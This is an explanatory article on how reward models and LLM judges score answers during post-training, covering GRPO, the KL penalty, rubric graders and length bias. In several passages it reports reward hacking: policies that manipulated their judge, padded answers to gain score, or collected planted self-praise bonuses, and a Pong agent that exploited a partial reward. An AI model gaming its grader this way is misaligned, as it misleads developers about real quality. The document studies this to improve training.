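# LLM judges and reward models as training signals: how they score, what biases they have, and how training exploits them

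## How a model's answers are scored during training

A large language model first learns to predict the text in an enormous body of writing. During this stage, called pretraining, an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make each next token (a word or a piece of one) more probable given the tokens before it. The resulting model can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, sorts post-training into three categories. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference tuning scores the model's answers with a learned judge. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores them with a program, such as a unit test. In practice the categories overlap, and many developers now run the same reinforcement-learning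 algorithms with another language model scoring the answers instead of a program.

The language model being trained is called the policy. It writes answers to prompts, a second model called the grader gives each answer a numerical score, and an optimizer updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some graders are reward models, which output a single number for a prompt and an answer, usually after training on pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked. Others are LLM judges, which are language models prompted or further trained to grade answers in text. Both kinds of score only approximate quality, so if a grader favors length or a confident tone, the policy will tend to produce longer and more confident answers, whether or not they are better.

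Training produces too many answers for people to score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, describes training on about 144,000 questions with 64 sampled answers to each. One pass over those questions yields about 9.2 million answers, and a person who scored one every five seconds would need about 12,800 hours. A page of algebra would take longer than five seconds to score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors took three to five seconds just to compare two video clips, each one or two seconds long.

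Programs can score answers fast enough for training, but only on some tasks. They can compare a final answer in mathematics with the known one, run tests on code or validate a format, but they can't judge whether a condolence letter is kind. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists creative writing, instruction following, healthcare and scientific assistance among the areas where developers now train with an LLM judge.

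An LLM judge costs less than human raters but can still take a lot of compute. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used four machines with eight GPUs each to train the policy, and another four to run the judge when it wrote out its reasoning.

### One training step

Liu and colleagues, for example, trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In their runs, the trainer first draws a batch of prompts from a pool of about 117,000. The prompts don't need reference answers. The policy then writes eight answers to each prompt, choosing words with some randomness so that the answers differ, and the judge scores each answer from 0 to 9.

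An algorithm then turns the scores into changes in the policy. Liu and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced and which, according to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), is now common in the post-training of reasoning models. GRPO ignores the absolute level of the scores and compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ answers with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

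$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy is prompted to explain inflation and writes four answers, which the judge scores 7, 5, 4 and 4. The mean score is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.22.

| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | +2 | +1.63 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | −1 | −0.82 |
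| D | 4 | −1 | −0.82 |

The optimizer raises the probability of A and lowers the probabilities of C and D. B contributes nothing to the update. The trainer then samples new answers from the updated policy and repeats the cycle, up to 1,200 times in these runs.

GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token in it. If an answer wins because of a clear example but also opens by complimenting the user, the update reinforces both the example and the compliment. Over many groups, the effect on compliments should average out because losing answers will contain them too, unless the grader gives higher scores to answers that compliment the user.

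An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict an answer's expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. Both algorithms also clip their updates. Once a token's new probability leaves a band around the old one (from 20% below to 30% above in Liu and colleagues' settings), moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective.

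Dividing by the standard deviation means that a grader that barely distinguishes the answers still produces a full-strength update. If the four scores had been 5.2, 5.0, 4.9 and 4.9, the gaps would be a tenth as large but the advantages would be the same. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, drops the division, so the advantages in this example would shrink to 0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1.

If all the scores tie, there is nothing to learn from the group. (The formula would also divide by zero, so implementations such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator.) Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked this out exactly for right-or-wrong marks. With $k$ correct answers out of $G$, the GRPO update equals the contrast between the correct and incorrect answers multiplied by

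$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

which is 0.5 for an even split of eight answers, about 0.33 when one of the eight is right, and zero when they all agree. On a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, they calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous and so teach nothing.

A model grader that gives fractional scores rarely produces exact ties, so fewer groups of answers drop out. This is partly a benefit, but when the answers in a group are equally good, the direction of the update depends on score differences caused by something other than quality, such as noise or a bias toward bullet points.

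### The objective and the KL penalty

If the score were the only thing to maximize, the policy could wander to any kind of text that scores well. The standard objective therefore charges it for distance:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \; - \; \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

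Here $r(x,y)$ is the grader's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives that answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference to give some answer, the logarithm is about 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty lowers that answer's score by 0.3 points.

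Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave two reasons for this penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. It keeps the policy from collapsing to a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters because a reward model's score is reliable only for the kind of text it was trained on.

Developers differ in how heavily they rely on the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used a $\beta$ of 0.04. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero because the penalty did not improve performance, and *AgentMath* also left the penalty out, to encourage exploration. Clipping is no substitute for the penalty because it limits only how far a single update can move the model, and many small updates can still add up to a large change.

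### Fixed pairs and fresh answers

Developers can also train on preferences more simply, without sampling or a separate grader. They collect a fixed set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and train the policy to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known method of this kind, uses far less compute than generating and scoring new text at every step.

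Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested how much performance is lost by training on answer pairs from a fixed dataset instead of new pairs generated by the current policy, called on-policy samples. They used the same loss function in both conditions and changed only the source of the answers. A preference model picked the winner in each on-policy pair. The researchers matched runs by KL divergence from the starting model and used a separate "golden" preference model to judge the results. On all four datasets (one of summaries, two of helpfulness and harmlessness, one of chatbot comparisons), the on-policy runs generally did better at equal divergence and reached a higher peak, though the difference at the peak was smaller on two of the four.

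The result is surprising because the on-policy runs had no extra human information. Their preference model had learned from the same pairs that the fixed-data runs used. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations, but neither wider coverage nor better answers in the fixed dataset accounted for the gap. Policies trained on fixed pairs were better at telling the preferred answer from the rejected one, yet they wrote worse answers. Using a fixed dataset close to what the starting policy would have written did help. The study used open datasets, no state-of-the-art models, and a model instead of people to judge answers, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current systems.

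*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that, on 2,000 prompts from a public preference dataset, the starting policies tended to give their own samples a higher probability than the answers in the dataset. Much of what a fixed pair teaches therefore concerns text that the policy seldom produces. *DeepSeekMath* compared training on correct answers from the current policy with training on correct answers from the initial model, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The results were similar at first, but the current policy's answers gave better results later, once the policy had moved away from where it started. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that fresh sampling is also limited, because good behaviour that the policy almost never tries will almost never earn a reward.

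As training changes the policy, the reward model also has to score answers unlike any in its training data. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) noted that most of the comparisons used to train their reward model came from supervised policies, and only some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

When Christiano and colleagues collected human comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The learned reward had captured only part of the game. To remedy this, they kept collecting comparisons as the agent changed. *DeepSeekMath* similarly retrained its reward model on the policy's newer answers, mixed with 10% of older data.

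### From human comparisons to rubrics

Christiano and colleagues brought reward learning from comparisons to large-scale reinforcement learning, using simulated robots and Atari games. Their system asked people about less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took under an hour of human time. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons that took thousands of hours to label. Labellers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only imitated examples. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to general instructions and produced InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers. The reward model learned from rankings on 33,000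 prompts, then scored answers to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Human rankings were still the bottleneck, so researchers began to get rankings from a model instead. Bai and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback in 2022. In 2024 Guo and colleagues moved the model's feedback into the training loop. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the current policy writes two answers at each iteration, a language model picks the better one, and the policy learns from that choice. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues that a choice between two answers conveys little information, and proposes that the AI grader supply a reward instead. In 2025 and 2026 many groups turned to rubrics, which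 are written lists of criteria that an LLM judge applies to each answer. Wang and colleagues cite Gunjal and colleagues (2025) among the first examples.

### Proxy reward, true quality and reward hacking

All these methods maximize a proxy reward, the score that the grader gives. What the developer wants is true quality: a correct diagnosis, say, or a summary that leaves nothing important out. Wang and colleagues write the judge's score as a sum,

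$$J(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is true quality, $B$ collects the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is noise. Noise that has nothing to do with the content of an answer favours no particular kind of answer and tends to average out over many samples. Bias does not, because it rewards the same trait every time.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising true quality. Wang and colleagues formalize this as the average of $B$ rising over training while the average of $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ stays flat or falls. The Pong agent is a clear example because its learned reward rose while it scored no points. Reward hacking does not require intent to deceive. The definition leaves out a common mixed case, in which answers become both better and longer and the score overstates the improvement. A developer who watches only the score cannot distinguish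 that case from hacking or from improvement that the score measures accurately.

In real training nobody observes $r_{\mathrm{true}}$, so experiments need a substitute. Stiennon and colleagues had human labellers compare summaries from policies at different strengths of optimization. Other studies use a gold judge, a stronger or independent grader that does not supply the policy's rewards. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model far larger than the judges they trained. The smaller judges learned from its scores and alone supplied the rewards during policy training. gpt-oss-120b later graded the policies' answers to about 1,000 held-out prompts. Wang and colleagues instead introduced a bias deliberately by adding a known bonus, for self-praise for example, to an ordinary judge's score. They tracked the two parts separately, which shows exactly when the policy starts to collect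 the bonus. The ordinary judge also has biases, so its score is only a reference for quality.

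## How reward models, judges and rubrics produce a score

GRPO needs one number for each answer. The several kinds of grader that can supply it differ in their inputs and in how much computation they use. The table counts the calls each kind makes for a group of eight answers to one prompt, assuming a rubric of ten criteria.

| Grader | Input to one call | Output | Calls for eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
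| Reward model | Prompt and one answer | A number | 8 |
| Pointwise judge | Instructions, prompt and one answer | A score | 8 |
| Pairwise judge | Instructions, prompt and two answers | The better answer | 28, or 56 with both orders |
| Reference-checking judge | Question, known answer and one answer | Match or no match | 8 |
| Rubric grader | Prompt, one answer and one or more criteria | A mark for each criterion | 8 with the whole list in one call, 80 with one criterion per call |

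A reward model processes an answer once and outputs a number. A judge that reasons in writing takes more compute because it may generate thousands of tokens before it reaches a score.

### Reward models

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer. The original layer gives probabilities for the next token, and the new one gives a single number. To train it on ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for deriving a ranking from paired comparisons. It converts the scores of the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ into a predicted probability that a labeller would choose $y_w$:

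$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores one explanation of inflation at 1.3 and another at 0.5. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first is 0.69. If the labeller did prefer the first, the loss is 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the labeller preferred the second, the loss is 1.17, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient a little more than twice as large (0.69 instead of 0.31). The label doesn't record why the labeller chose that explanation, so the model can lower its loss by using any feature that tends to separate preferred answers from rejected ones.

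The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. It would stay the same if every answer to one prompt gained 5 points and every answer to another lost 3. The data therefore don't determine how scores on different prompts compare, so a limerick that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than a proof that scores 1.

An offset shared by all the answers to a prompt does no harm in GRPO, which cancels it by subtracting the group's mean score. But it can mislead a developer who filters a dataset by keeping every answer above a fixed score, because the cut-off may be strict on some prompts and lax on others.

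A gap of 0.8 between two scores predicts that 69% of labellers would prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 1.6 predicts 83%. GRPO discards much of the information in the size of the gap when it divides by the standard deviation. The model also assumes that all the answers to a prompt lie on one scale. If labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

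A scalar reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. A judge that writes out its assessment can produce a different one on each run, so a developer can use more compute to run it several times and combine the results.

### Pointwise judges and the expected score

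A pointwise LLM judge can work without special training. The developer writes grading instructions, inserts the prompt and one answer, and extracts a number from the judge's reply. Liu, Yu and colleagues based their instructions on precise instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. They added a rule and some formatting guardrails after preliminary runs in which policies tended to produce text that manipulated the judge.

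Whole-number scores are coarse, so the answers in a group can easily tie. Liu, Yu and colleagues instead used the expected score,

$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\, p(x)$$

where $x$ is now a possible score and $p(x)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to it, rescaled so that the ten probabilities add up to one. Suppose the judge's probabilities for two answers are as follows.

| Answer | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Most likely score | Expected score |
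|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 20% | 7 | 6.9 |
| B | 10% | 50% | 40% | 7 | 7.3 |

The most likely scores tie, but B's expected score is 0.4 higher. That gap could mean that B is better, or only that it contains a phrase the judge tends to score highly.

The expected score probably helps less when the judge reasons before scoring, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning already written. If that reasoning concludes that the answer deserves a 7, nearly all the probability will fall on 7. Liu, Wang and colleagues get finer scores by running the judge several times and adding up the results. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, gives whole numbers from 1 to 10, so eight runs produce a total between 8 and 80. They also trained a small second reward model to recognize faulty assessments, which can help guide how the scores are combined.

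Scoring takes much more compute when the judge reasons first. In the experiments of Liu, Yu and colleagues, a judge could write up to 4,096 tokens about an answer of at most 2,048. A full policy run took about 120 hours with 32 GPUs reserved for the judge, or about 3,840 GPU-hours for grading.

### Pairwise judges and win rates

A pairwise judge receives two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. To get a reward for each answer, the trainer can compare every answer with every other in its group and use its win rate:

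$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j)$$

Here $P(y_i \succ y_j)$ is 1 if answer $i$ wins, 0 if it loses, and one half if the verdict changes when the two answers swap places. For example, if A beats the other three answers, B beats C and D, and the judge picks whichever of C and D comes first, then A gets a reward of 1, B gets 0.67, and C and D get 0.17 each.

The average win rate in a group is always one half, however good the answers are. This reward would stay flat over training even if the policy improved a great deal, so the developer needs an outside comparison to see progress. When the judge gives only a verdict, win rates also don't reflect margins, so an answer that wins narrowly gets as much credit as one that wins easily.

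Comparing every pair among $G$ answers takes $G(G-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 28 for eight answers, 120 for sixteen and 2,016 for the groups of 64 used in *DeepSeekMath*. Running each comparison in both orders, to check whether the verdict depends on which answer comes first, doubles those numbers. Liu, Yu and colleagues chose pointwise scoring for most of their experiments because pairwise grading took so much more computation with GRPO. Comparing each answer with one fixed baseline answer takes only $G$ comparisons, but plain verdicts then show only whether each answer beat the baseline.

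### Reference-checking judges

Many questions have a known answer that people can phrase in several ways. If the answer key has "the inner membrane of the mitochondrion" and the policy writes "the inner mitochondrial membrane", a program that compares the text character by character will mark it wrong. A reference-checking judge receives the question, the known answer and the policy's answer, and decides whether the two answers match. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Liu, Yu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ma and colleagues in which a reasoning judge had an advantage over a rule-based checker on general reasoning tasks.

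The judge doesn't have to solve the problem, which makes this easier than grading open-ended writing. But all-or-nothing marks bring back the problem of ties, and mistakes can have a large effect. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and the judge accepts one of them. That answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. If the judge had rejected all eight, the group would have had no effect on the policy. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers of a given kind that a judge accepts as correct. It therefore matters most on hard questions, where the policy produces few correct answers to compete with the accepted wrong one.

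The reference can also be a body of text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge that checks answers sentence by sentence for factual claims that the context, such as retrieved documents or tool call results, doesn't support. Moonshot trained the judge for this task and used it as a reward model.

### Rubric graders

With a rubric, the judge gives a separate mark for each criterion, and a program combines the marks. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum. Dividing it by the total weight gives the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

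$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $c_k$ and $s(c_k,x,y)$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Here is a possible rubric for the inflation prompt, with marks for one answer:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Defines inflation as a general rise in prices | 3 | Yes |
| Gives a concrete example | 2 | Yes |
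| Names at least one cause | 2 | No |
| Stays under 150 words | 1 | Yes |

The answer scores 6 out of 8, or 0.75. An answer that got the definition wrong but met the other criteria, by giving an example and a cause and being brief, would still score 0.63, which the rubric's author may not have intended. Two answers with the same marks tie even if one is much better written, because this rubric has no criterion for prose quality.

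Some developers use one fixed set of principles for all prompts, and others have a model write a new rubric for each prompt. According to Shan and Shao, yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, written critiques are more expressive but hard to convert into a number, and descriptions of several performance levels fall in between. In their table of methods, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses either a weighted sum or implicit aggregation, in which the judge considers the whole rubric and gives one score. Implicit aggregation needs fewer calls to the judge, but nobody can trace the score back to particular criteria.

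The choice of criteria can affect accuracy. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, on a set of difficult chat comparisons. It judged 59.1% of them correctly without written principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote for itself. It reached 68.0% with principles written by GPT-4o, after the researchers had kept only those that led to correct verdicts. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles (75.9%, against 76.1% without any). The 68.0% shows what good principles could achieve, but the filter used known labels, which a developer may not have.

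### Training a judge to reason before it scores

A general-purpose model can judge answers without further training, but developers often train it for the task. They can use the same kind of reinforcement learning that they use for mathematics, because a program can check a judge's choice against a label even when no program can grade the answers themselves. For example, if a label records which of two poems is better, a program can check whether the judge picked that poem.

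Training a judge often starts with having it imitate another judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, their gold judge, score answers from other models, and kept about 164,000 training examples after filtering. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its reasoning and final scores. For comparison, they also trained judges to predict the score directly, without reasoning.

Next comes reinforcement learning on agreement with the known scores. The judge writes eight assessments of the same answer, and GRPO reinforces those whose scores come closest to the gold judge's. If $s$ is the gold judge's score and $\hat{s}$ is the score from the judge in training, the reward is

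$$\frac{81 - (\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

or −1 if the output contains no valid score. When the gold score is 7, a prediction of 5 earns 0.95 and a prediction of 0 earns 0.40. The gentle slope means that near misses cost little. In practice, most of the improvement at this stage came from better formatting. After imitation alone, 5–10% of the outputs were malformed, for instance because the judge repeated itself endlessly, and reinforcement learning cut that share to below 1%.

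DeepSeek-GRM was trained to write its own principles, then a critique of each answer, then the scores. In the imitation stage, its developers sampled many assessments and discarded those that disagreed with the labels, along with questions on which every assessment was right. Some questions were too hard to yield any correct assessments, so they sometimes revealed the best answer in the prompt. The resulting critiques sometimes contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks, which the developers saw as a reason to add reinforcement learning. In that stage, an assessment received a reward of +1 if it scored the best answer highest and −1 otherwise. A stronger KL penalty preserved the format and helped prevent severe biases.

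In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They trained on 22,000 pairs of better and worse answers, which needed no human labels. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer failed to reach the known solution. For 17,000 real user prompts, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version, and that answer served as the worse one. This method is cheap, but it mostly teaches a judge to notice answers that miss the request rather than subtler differences in quality.

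Whitehouse and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge only when it chose correctly with the answers in both orders, to discourage it from favouring whichever came first. They used the same pairs to train a pointwise version, which scored each answer separately from 0 to 10. It was rewarded if the better answer got the higher score, so training didn't require labels for the correct scores.

The larger pairwise judge was right on 69.6% of pairs in PPE, a benchmark that combines human preferences with questions that have correct answers. The Llama model it started from scored 65.8%, and another judge trained on the same training pairs with DPO scored 67.9%. The gain over the Llama model was larger on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, where accuracy rose from 48.6% to 60.0%. The judge had to be right with the two responses in both orders, so one that guessed independently each time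 would get 25%.

Graders that write out their reasoning are not always more accurate. In the same PPE comparison, DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter scalar reward model scored 67.5%, while a single run of DeepSeek-GRM, a model of the same size, scored 62.2%. These benchmarks all use fixed sets of answers. A later section covers how well reasoning judges work when a policy trains against them.

### What developers disclose about their graders

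Public accounts of the graders behind large released models are much less complete than the research papers. DeepSeek stated in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that its V3 model graded its own answers to open-ended questions, with several votes per judgement. On RewardBench, a test of graders, V3 averaged 87.0% with one vote and 89.6% with six. DeepSeek didn't explain in that passage how it turned the votes into a training reward.

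In Moonshot's July 2025 account of Kimi K2, the model writes several answers to a prompt, then acts as a critic and ranks them through pairwise comparisons against rubrics. The core rubrics express the values Moonshot wants its assistant to have, the prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's data team writes others for particular kinds of instruction. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but the critic may weigh the rest against its own prior preferences, so the rubrics don't fully determine the ranking.

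Moonshot first trained the critic on a mixture of open and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic with the policy's newest answers to tasks where a program can check the answer. Moonshot reasoned that a critic grounded in checkable results would also judge subjective tasks better and would keep up as the policy changed. That is plausible, but the description of the method includes no experiment testing whether skill at recognizing correct mathematics carries over to judging an essay, for example. It also doesn't explain how a ranking becomes the numerical reward that the training algorithm needs.

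By February 2026, Moonshot was using LLM judges to grade chat assistants, coding agents, search agents and agents that produce artifacts such as documents. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls these judges generative reward models. They grade helpfulness, relevance, level of detail, the visual quality of artifacts and adherence to instructions, among other things. Where a program can check the result, the judges' scores supplement that check. Moonshot used several alternative rubrics to keep the policy from overfitting to any one of them. The report's description of the reward function omits the rubrics, their weights and the rule for combining the judges' scores with the programs' results.

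Shan and Shao also list GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers report using rubric-like criteria, and note that the documentation is often partial. According to their survey, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using rubric-guided training data and a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify.

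## Why graders favour longer answers

In datasets of ranked answers, the preferred answer is often the longer one. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, checked three datasets then popular for training open reward models. The longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions. It won 59.6% in a set of technical answers from Stack Exchange, where users' upvotes decided the winner, and 63.1% in RLCD, where a language model wrote both a helpful answer and a deliberately unhelpful one.

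People often have a good reason to prefer a longer answer, because it has room for an example, a caveat or a second cause. They may also pick it just because it looks thorough.

A reward model given only which of two answers was longer would still lower its loss on this data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its loss on the WebGPT pairs would be lowest if it scored the longer answer 0.23 higher, because that gap predicts that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time, which matches the data. On RLCD the best gap would be 0.54. These advantages are small, but length is much easier to detect than an error in an explanation.

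Singhal and colleagues' reward models relied on length more than those percentages suggest. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD. The WebGPT model picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, not much better than always choosing the longer one.

To find out why, the researchers recorded the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers over several passes through the training data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the model was confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer, even when the label favoured the shorter one. A small set of easy pairs, in which length predicted the label, may therefore have had a disproportionate effect. Imbalance in the data was not the whole cause, because the correlation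 only fell to 0.62 when the researchers removed RLCD pairs until longer answers won and lost equally often.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same pattern in a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored 4,000 answers from a supervised model, and the scores rose strongly with length. They also pointed out that a reward model can use length as a shortcut and still do very well on held-out pairs from the same dataset, because length predicts the labels there too. The shortcut fails once a policy writes text unlike the answers in that dataset.

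### What early policies gained from length

Singhal and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO against these reward models. They grouped answers from before and after training into 20-token length bins and compared the average rewards within each bin. Answers in the same bin have nearly the same length, so any gain in reward within a bin must come mostly from something other than length.

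| Dataset | Average length before training | Average length after training | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27% |

The Stack Exchange policy started close to its length limit, so it had little room to gain reward by writing more. The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few bins held many answers from both before and after training. In another run, tripling the KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the share was 15%.

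The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

An answer of the target length scores 1, and an answer half as long scores 0.5. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per dataset.

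| Source of the answers | WebGPT win rate | Stack Exchange win rate | RLCD win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight samples from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training on length alone did about as well as training on the learned reward. The simulated annotators may favour longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the policy had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. If so, some of the improvement people credited to learned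 rewards in 2023 may not have required any information about quality beyond what the starting model already had.

### Correlation between score and length

The simplest way to measure length bias is to correlate scores with lengths. Shen and colleagues' plot pools answers to different prompts, which can mislead because some prompts need longer answers than others and because a reward model's scores aren't comparable across prompts. Calculating the correlation separately for each prompt avoids both problems. It also matches GRPO, which compares only answers to the same prompt.

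Even among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length overstates the bias when longer answers really are better. Suppose a grader gives one point for each correct cause of inflation and ignores everything else. Four answers of 50, 100, 150 and 200 words name one, two, three and four correct causes. The correlation is 1, but the grader has no length bias, since adding 100 words of filler to any answer would not change its score.

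LLM judges, like reward models, favour longer answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier research that split a judge's preferences into one part that depends on the amount of information in an answer and another that doesn't depend on length. According to that research, longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a stricter definition, under which a feature is spurious if expected true quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the answer's other measured features are fixed. Length may not count as spurious under this definition simply because nobody has measured the useful content that tends to come with it. They also stress that a reward model's reliance on a feature depends on the answers used to measure that reliance, so a benchmark figure may not hold for the answers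 a policy writes later.

Answer length and score are much less correlated in newer reward models than in those studied in 2023. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. On 512 general prompts with 64 candidate answers each, the absolute value of the within-prompt correlation averaged 0.10. Singhal and colleagues used different prompts and answers, so the comparison is rough, but that difference probably doesn't explain the whole fall from about 0.6.

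*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports even smaller numbers for LLM judges. It correlates the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with expert human labels. All 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had correlations below 0.011. The tests used a single grading template with the models' built-in reasoning turned off, and the paper warns against concluding that the problem is solved.

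If longer answers on MT-Bench tend to be better, a perfect judge would favour them somewhat, so a judge whose verdicts show zero correlation with length might be penalizing it. Checking this would require computing the same correlation for the human verdicts on those pairs.

### Pairs matched on content

A more direct test changes the length of an answer while keeping its content fixed. Fein and colleagues did this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem, they had a Llama model write a correct solution and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then lengthened the correct solution to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether it scores the original or the longer version of the correct solution.

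None of the five models met that standard. An older model, based on the small language model DeBERTa, usually chose the correct solution when that solution was verbose but did no better than chance when it was concise. Its higher accuracy on the verbose pairs therefore came from favouring length, not from better mathematics.

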